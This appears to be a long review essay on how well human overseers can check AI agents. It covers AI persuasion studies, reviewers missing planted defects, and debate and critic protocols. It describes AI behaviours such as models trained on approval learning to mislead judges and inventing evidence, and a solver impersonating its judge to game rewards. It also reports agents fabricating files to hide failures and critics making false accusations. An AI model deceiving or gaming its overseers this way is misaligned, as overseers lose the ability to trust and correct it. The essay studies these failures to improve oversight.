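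*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters had chosen the issues and could win cash prizes, yet the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than they did. The systems also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and raising money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

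The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the other side had made things up.

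None of this contradicts the prosecutor's 60% limit, which applies to rational readers. People who respond to the sheer number of claims are more like the naive judge, who convicts everyone.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report how many people changed sides, which is closer to an overseer's yes or no. Among those who had opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The manager in the earlier example stops six bad proposals and nine good ones, which makes her say worth 21. If an agent talked her out of 48% of each kind of refusal, her say would still be worth about 11. To make it worthless, the agent would have to overturn all her refusals or concentrate on the ones that matter most.

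These effects faded over time, with the AI's effect shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The fading does little to protect an overseer who approves an action minutes after reading about it.

People's views change much less when nobody is openly trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

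The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. An overseer is less free to avoid the subject, because her agent writes about the decision in front of her every time it asks for approval, and her job is to read what it writes.

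## What researchers catch when they review long runs by AI agents

If an overseer's own judgement makes deference worthwhile, people who supervise agents today should be catching mistakes that the agents didn't report. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who supervise agents daily or almost daily. They worked mostly in AI, neuroscience and human-computer interaction, and gave coding agents complex research tasks. Runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours, and most interviewees then needed at least an hour to make sense of the results.

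### Choices the agents didn't mention

All 12 researchers had trouble working out what their agent had decided and why. One saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. Another described points where the agent could have gone five ways and picked one without saying so, though the choice was a matter of taste. Written plans didn't prevent this, because they left open which hypotheses to pursue first and how to resolve ambiguities.

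One engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan, and only later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. Another participant found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. In a third case, one incorrect condition in the code invalidated an experiment, and the researcher noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

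These people caught errors that their agents had missed, and they did so with knowledge the agents lacked or hadn't used. But interviewees can only report errors that somebody eventually found, so we can't tell from their stories what share of errors got through.

One computational neuroscientist's agent sometimes listed its options with reasons for each, and the neuroscientist then followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. The value of the neuroscientist's oversight depends on whether their choices in the other 20% of cases turned out better than the agent's, which nobody measured. The agent also decided which options to list. If it considered a decision too minor to mention, perhaps the choice of sample size, the neuroscientist had no chance to overrule it.

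### A map of the run

Suh and colleagues built a tool, also called Atlas, to make such choices easier to see. It draws the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node for each turn the agent took. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a recorded reason for each rejection. Clicking on a node shows what the agent did and how that step was meant to serve the goal. The papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings also appear in six other views, including a timeline, a table and a graph of how they relate. Researchers can trace each item back to the steps that produced it.

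Fourteen researchers tried Atlas on runs about their own research questions. Each had about 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. On average, a run contained 170 papers, experiments and other items, along with 22 options that the agent had put off and six that it had ruled out. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without. Much of the difference came from how the information was arranged, since the chat window held the same facts about abandoned directions in running text, where participants often failed to find them.

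Suh and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood a run, and acknowledge that this doesn't show that they verified the run more accurately. The best evidence of a caught error comes from a later trial, in which six participants used the tool freely for about a week. One of them thought, from the chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset.

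The tree also depends on what the agent writes down. At one stage of each research cycle, the agent is instructed to state what it selected and list two or three alternatives it put off. If it doesn't notice that it has made a choice, it can't list the alternatives. A decision to limit a sample to 20 might therefore not appear as a branch, and the reviewer would still have to open the code to find it.

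### How many errors reviewers find

Researchers have to plant errors to learn what share of them people miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the programs. Two of the six programs contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had told participants beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions.

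Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. All 71 would have remained if the agent had handed in its programs unreviewed, so human review clearly helped. But participants usually didn't realize when a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where one did, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made some check beyond the required one, but it often wasn't suited to finding the defect. For example, one program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have found nothing wrong, whereas testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced revealing evidence of this kind in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise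 what it meant.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Better displays may raise a reviewer's confidence more than her accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Half of the people whose agent did this noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

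For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary display. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting right ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the ordinary one.

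### Approving by habit

Mitchell and colleagues describe several weaknesses, besides the volume of material, that could explain such results. One is *automation bias*, in which people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Another is *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring may account for some of the neuroscientist's 80%, though the agent's recommendations may simply have been good. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view first.

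A run of good results also makes people complacent. In the programming study, participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program had come in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

In a much larger test of Claude Code's permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

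Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users leaves out people who have stopped reading permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A user may not know whether a given command is safe, but she knows what she wants the program to do and can use that knowledge to judge a plan. It may therefore make sense to ask people about plans and leave single commands to automatic checks. However, the engineer in the interviews had checked the plan, and the agent made the error while carrying it out.

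Many organisations still rely on reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. However, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

### Training an agent on its reviewers' approval

Careless approvals can do lasting damage if developers use them to train the next version of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed reports, and training on those approvals produces more such reports.

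*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested an early form of this worry. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The researchers trained small language models to produce outputs that an automatic stand-in for human judges rated highly. They then recruited 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Some read the model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long text, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The others had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

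| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a general stand-in | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, with a stand-in built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes by inventing evidence and sometimes by picking real passages from the text. Their faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote.

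In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults. In the question task, the stand-in judge never saw the text that the questions were about, and the model saw so little of it that in about 87% of cases it couldn't have determined the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the judge and the model enough of the text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting its judge. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

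Because this fault made the original experiment unlike normal training, it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. It still shows how badly reviewers can do against a model that has learned to persuade. The fault also made the experiment resemble the case that worries critics of deference, because the stand-in judge approved answers without seeing the text, much as an overseer approves actions based on a summary.

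### Checking five statements at random

Among the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are audits that compare an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions. An overseer doesn't have time to compare everything, but she can take a sample. Suppose the agent's report on a long run makes 40 statements, four of them misleading, and she checks five at random against the log. The chance that she finds at least one of the four is

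1 − (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 43%.

If she does this for ten such reports, she has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.573¹⁰) of catching the agent at least once. An agent that habitually misleads her is therefore unlikely to go undetected for long, even though she checks only an eighth of what it writes.

This assumes that she recognises every misleading statement she checks, but the programming study suggests that she often won't. The table shows what happens if she recognises only two in five, and if the report contains one misleading statement instead of four.

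| Misleading statements out of 40 | Share she recognises | Caught in one report | Caught at least once in ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 43% | 99.6% |
| 4 | two in five | 19% | 88% |
| 1 | all | 12.5% | 74% |
| 1 | two in five | 5% | 40% |

The length of the report matters little if the share of misleading statements stays the same. If 400 of 4,000 statements were misleading, five random checks would still find at least one 41% of the time. But if a long report contained only one decisive error, like the faulty condition that ruined an experiment, checking five of 4,000 statements would find it once in 800 tries.

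Take again the agent with 90 good proposals worth 1 each and ten bad ones worth −5 each. Suppose that only the bad proposals come with misleading statements, four in each report, and that the overseer refuses a proposal whenever her five checks find one. She stops about 4.3 of the bad proposals and none of the good ones, so her power to refuse adds about 21 to the total value. If the agent's reports on its good proposals are equally careless, the same policy makes her refuse 43% of all proposals, which lowers the total by about 17. When a check finds a misleading statement, she would do better to look more closely before refusing.

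All these figures depend on her drawing the sample herself, after the agent has finished its report. If she always checked the first five statements, the agent could put the misleading ones further down, and if she let it choose the examples, it could choose flattering ones. *"Trust me on this"* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers used a simulated car that drove badly only in the left-hand lane. They showed 160 people five episodes, all accurate records of its driving, and then asked them when they would take over. People who saw episodes chosen to make the car's behaviour predictable picked the right moments more often than people who saw less informative ones.

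The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to edit it. A program that automatically records every command meets these conditions better than the agent's own notes do. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents fabricated files to conceal failures. A reviewer who checked a report against a fabricated file would wrongly confirm the report.

### What single checks leave standing

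The overseer must also be able to judge each statement separately, but checking statements this way doesn't reveal omissions. A manager who reads five true facts in favour of moving to a new hosting company can check all five and find nothing wrong. To discover what the agent left out, she has to sample from the full record instead of the report. That works well if the summary hides most of the evidence. If 35 of 40 facts are against the move, a random sample of five will have a majority against it 99% of the time, while all five of the agent's facts favour it.

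Drawing entries at random works much less well for catching one important omission. If only one of 40 entries mentions a serious outage, her five draws will include it only one time in eight. If the agent never looked into outages, there is no entry for her to draw. A participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues trusted that the agent's search had been complete, and said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

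A report can also mislead as a whole even when each statement in it matches the log. Suh and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks an agent why telling language models to reason step by step improves their accuracy on some tests but not others. By the next morning the agent has read more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers.

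Every score in the agent's report might be accurate, yet the conclusion might hold only for those two families under that rule. The researcher could then check every score against the log and find no error. Questioning the agent for inconsistencies wouldn't help either if it honestly thought the two families were representative. She would have to ask what happened to the other four families, and an expert is more likely to ask this than someone who knows the field only from the agent's report.

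## Debates before human and AI judges

If a researcher doesn't think to ask about the other four families of models, a second AI system might raise the question because it gains by proving the first one wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way. Two agents answer the same question, then take turns making statements to a human judge, who decides which agent wins. Whatever one gains, the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

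If the claim is true, the overseer, who is the judge here, only needs each agent to want to win. She doesn't have to trust either agent's values. Her decision could then be worth something even if both agents could predict her reaction to every summary, because neither would control everything she reads.

### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

Suppose an agent argues that a hosting company is reliable. It offers ten claims that would together prove this, supports each claim with ten more, and supports each of those with ten log entries, for 1,000 entries in all. If the company is unreliable, at least one of the ten claims must be wrong. The opponent names that claim, then the faulty support beneath it, then the false entry. The manager checks only that entry, and whichever agent was wrong about it loses.

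Irving and colleagues describe the advantage of debate in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they take. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which includes all of NP as well as problems such as working out who wins certain board games under perfect play.

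Opposed agents can also inform a judge without arguing, by choosing which facts she sees. Irving and colleagues tried this with pictures of handwritten digits and an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. Two agents competed to sway its classification by revealing pixels. This raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The courtroom example helps explain such gains. Eight of the ten facts in each file point to the right verdict, yet a naive judge who hears only from the prosecutor is right 30% of the time. If the prosecutor and defence counsel each show one fact, the judge always sees one incriminating fact and one favourable one. These cancel out, so she acquits everyone, as she would have done without evidence, and is right 70% of the time.

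When each side shows three facts, the judge is right every time. An innocent defendant's lawyer shows three favourable facts, and even a naive judge can see that the defendant is innocent, because no guilty person's file contains more than two. The prosecutor's three incriminating facts prove guilt in the same way. Letting the judge decide now gains 70 points over letting the prosecutor decide.

Debate works because the side that is wrong runs out of facts. If a manager reads three facts for the move and three against, and only counts them, she learns nothing, since both agents can find three whether the 40 facts divide evenly or 35 to five. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies debates restricted to statements about elementary features of the world, and warns that in some debates a compelling lie can defeat the correct answer.

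### Stories that the judge hadn't read

In early experiments with people in 2022, Parrish and colleagues staged debates of one or two turns about difficult reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Results improved when researchers hid the text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could quote passages, and the judge knew the quotes were genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before the judge. The adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. Debate beat consultancy here and again in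 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where language models argued and human judges outperformed AI judges.

Debate had less of an advantage when the judge could see all the information. In a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, AI judges did not consistently do better on mathematics, code and logic questions with a debate than by answering the questions themselves. So part of the earlier advantage probably came from debaters finding the right passage for a judge who couldn't read the full text.

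That is still useful to an overseer. She may be allowed to open the log of a 19-hour run, but she has no time to read it, so her position is close to that of a judge who hasn't read the story. She would also need something like the certified quotations, because the log entries an opponent cites help her only if she can confirm they are real.

### Ten technologies and 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They picked ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an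 existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then changed its priorities because it judged such flights unviable.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each side wrote three contributions of up to 100 words each, without seeing its opponent's contribution for that round. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate, and rated their confidence each time. In the consultancy version, a single adviser defended one statement and answered the judge's questions. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

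The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a correct general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and half with a mistaken one. If most had started out right, high accuracy at the end might only have reflected what they already knew. But the experiment also needed enough judges who started out right to test whether a debate can lead people to give up a true belief.

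| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who heard one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

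An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The group also happened to start below chance, so a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points.

Two other groups read debates before a discussion, and their results make the finding more convincing. Judging by the reported percentages, 157 of the 324 people in the three groups (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. The debates helped, but about four in ten people still ended up with the wrong answer.

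The single adviser defended each statement equally often, so letting it decide would have produced the right answer half the time. People who listened to it did no better, so their judgment added almost nothing, and the conversation left them more confident. After a debate, people were right about eight percentage points more often than if a randomly chosen debater had decided.

An agent that was trying to answer correctly would have done far better than any of these people. Five commercial models that served as judges were right between 84% and 93% of the time before they read any arguments, and Opus 4.5 scores higher than they do on benchmarks. Suppose an honest agent would be right 85% of the time and a dishonest one would always choose the wrong statement. On questions like these, an overseer who is right 57.6% of the time would then do better to let the agent decide alone than to hold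 a debate if she thinks the agent is more than 68% likely to be honest (0.576 / 0.85).

She could also rely on a debate only when it leaves her highly confident. Among people who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the same pool. But people were that confident in only 28% of the judgements, so she would need another way to decide the rest.

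Most AI judges gained little from debate, and some did worse. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. Gemma's decline was also statistically significant, but Sonnet 4's could be chance. When the researchers instructed models to start from a false general belief, debate corrected some errors and made others worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% correct, while Sonnet 4 dropped from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the relevant facts were probably in these models' training data.

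### A critic that is free to agree

Assigning sides keeps an experiment tidy, but an agent in ordinary use isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let each system take its own view. One AI system solves a problem and defends its answer. A second, the *critic*, says whether it agrees with the answer. A weaker AI judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the same judge also decides without the critic's arguments.

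The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't earn a high score by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

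| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

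When the judge had simpler instructions, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points, so the critic's contribution on the three successful pairings was between 7 and 16 points. The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. In both those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view instead of checking it.

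These two faults occurred together, so five pairings are too few to show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems and concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right answers hardly any more often. If a manager's agent made ten bad proposals worth −5 each, the same improvement would stop at most one more of them and add about 4 or 5 to the total.

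This gain doesn't require a long exchange. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming tasks, adding a second adviser to argue for an answer did not close the gap, so the improvement came from the independent check rather than from extra reading.

Human reviewers often run checks that can't reveal the defect, so they might benefit in the same way. With the program that ignored refunds, a critic could tell the reviewer to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance is zero. The reviewer could do that in a minute, without having to trust the critic.

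In the successful pairings, judges did clearly better with the critic than when they heard the first agent alone, but their scores ended up within three points of the critic's own. Following the critic without a judge would therefore have worked about as well. The judge's checking may still matter because it discourages the critic from lying, an effect that can't be measured in an experiment without training.

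### Arguments that nobody can take apart

When the manager's two agents narrowed their dispute to one log entry, the opponent knew which of the ten claims was wrong, but in practice it may not know. A debater can build an argument with so many steps that its opponent can't find the mistake, even when it is sure the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. If an argument has 100 steps and one hidden error, an opponent that has to guess will find the error one time in a hundred. The judge can then no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true.

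Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the opponent's task to deal with this in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One agent, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover may then pick an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that every step holds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. If the prover doesn't know either, it can't show which estimate is wrong.

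The guarantee that an honest debater can win holds only if the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences between probabilities. This example nearly breaks that condition, because if each step were 99.9% likely to hold, the whole argument would be 90% likely to hold. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still found misaligned incentives.

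### Judges who share a weakness

Even a short argument can mislead a judge who responds to the wrong things in it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opposing debater protects the judge from this, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to be wordier, heavier in jargon, logically fallacious, or built around an early impression, and did so equally often for the true side and the false one.

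Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Style did not cause all of this shift, because the wordier versions also included an extra supporting reason. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rewrites that weren't selected this way might have less effect.

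Speaking order mattered more than any of this. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, an average of about 52%. An overseer can remove some of this effect by having both sides write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did. Spotting the manipulation also seemed to help. People who could tell which side the researchers had rewritten chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but only 30% of people could tell.

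Trained debaters would look for weaknesses like these. Voudouris, Witte and Akata called this *judge hacking* in June 2026 and, according to Carro and colleagues, proposed replacing the single judge with a varied jury. The arithmetic of majority voting shows both the promise and a danger of this idea. The table assumes that jurors make mistakes independently.

| Chance that one juror is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 | Majority of 101 |
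|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% | 94% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 16% |

If jurors are right slightly more than half the time, the majority of a large jury is right nearly every time. But if a debater finds a trick that lowers the average juror's accuracy to 45%, the majority is nearly always wrong. Variety among jurors matters because a trick that works on one kind of person should fail on enough of the others to keep the majority right.

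People in Carro and colleagues' experiment performed roughly in line with the first row. A majority vote was 62.5% accurate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. The researchers calculated these votes afterward from individual answers. When groups discussed the question, their accuracy stayed the same as it had been after they read the debate.

AI juries were less successful. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not reliably better than panels of three, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three, copies that were right but outnumbered gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for copies that were wrong and outnumbered. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panelists also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety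 raised accuracy.

An overseer who gets hundreds of requests a day can't convene a jury for each one, but a jury may make sense for a few consequential decisions, such as whether to hand work over to an AI system altogether.

### Training against an opponent

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Training makes the judge's weaknesses matter more, because a model rewarded for winning will discover whatever persuades her. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early sign that such training could help judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in its scoring instead of getting better at the task.

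The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. They knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training. In one version the model acted only as the solver, while in the other it also acted as a critic that attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critic, if there was one, earned the rest.

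Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval continued to rise. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

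The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability is more valuable, because developers without an answer key can't tell when the judge's approval has stopped indicating correct answers, so they can't stop training when performance peaks.

The researchers also limited the critic to 150 words, because in preliminary runs without a limit it wrote at great length and won on almost every problem. The limit left it less room to explain a subtle error. One version of its instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it rarely did so by the end of training because only objections earned it rewards.

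When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations and make false accusations. Letting the solver reply then kept the judge more accurate, whereas Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless. Their critics had not been trained to win, which may explain the difference.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who used easier problems that their model could mostly solve from the start. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections.

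In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic could learn to recognise correct solutions fairly well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of them. An honest opponent that knows the answer may therefore still lose, and how often this happens depends on the judge.

### What an opponent adds for the manager

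Suppose the manager's agent recommends the new hosting company and leaves out the one log entry, among 40, that records a serious outage. If she read five entries at random, she would usually miss it. A critic that has read all 40 and is rewarded when she rejects the recommendation should mention the outage every time, and she can check that claim against the log.

However, if the agent never looked into outages, a critic who reads only the agent's log will miss them too, so the critic needs some way to investigate for itself. It also has to differ from the agent in what it considers important. In the experiments by Carro, Elasky, Kenton and their colleagues, both sides of a debate were the same model. Two copies of an agent that overrates savings could debate the move at length without either thinking that outages are worth mentioning.

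The manager also has to know what an objection means. The 90 good proposals worth 1 each and the ten bad ones worth −5 each bring 40 if the agent decides alone. If the critic objects to eight of the bad proposals and nine of the good ones, and she refuses every proposal it objects to, the total is 81 − 10 = 71, so her say adds 31. If the critic has learned to object to everything, its objections don't help her tell good proposals from bad. Refusing every proposal it objected to would then bring the total to zero, a loss of 40, so she would have to work out for herself which objections were valid.

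This can work even if the critic does not share her goals, which is debate's main reply to the argument that deference is pointless. The critic only needs to benefit when the agent's mistakes are exposed. But if a hosting company had trained both systems to favour its own service, neither would have any reason to mention the outage.

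## Rival medical assistants and the protection that several biased advisers give

If a different hosting company had trained each of the manager's two systems, each system would gain by reporting the other company's outages. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied when such rivalry can replace an honest adviser. In their example, a doctor asks several AI assistants how to treat her patients. Each assistant favours good outcomes for patients, but it also favours the drug of the company that made or sponsored it.

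### Biases that cancel

Suppose three companies each have one drug and one medical assistant. For a certain patient, drug A is worth 6, drug B is worth 5 and drug C is worth 4. Each assistant adds 3 points to the value of its own company's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Company A's assistant | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Company B's assistant | 6 | 8 | 4 |
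| Company C's assistant | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Average of the assistants | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Each assistant ranks its own drug first, and company A's assistant is right about this patient only by luck. But exactly one of the three assistants adds the bonus to each drug, so a drug's average score is always one point above its benefit to the patient, and the averages rank the drugs as the doctor would.

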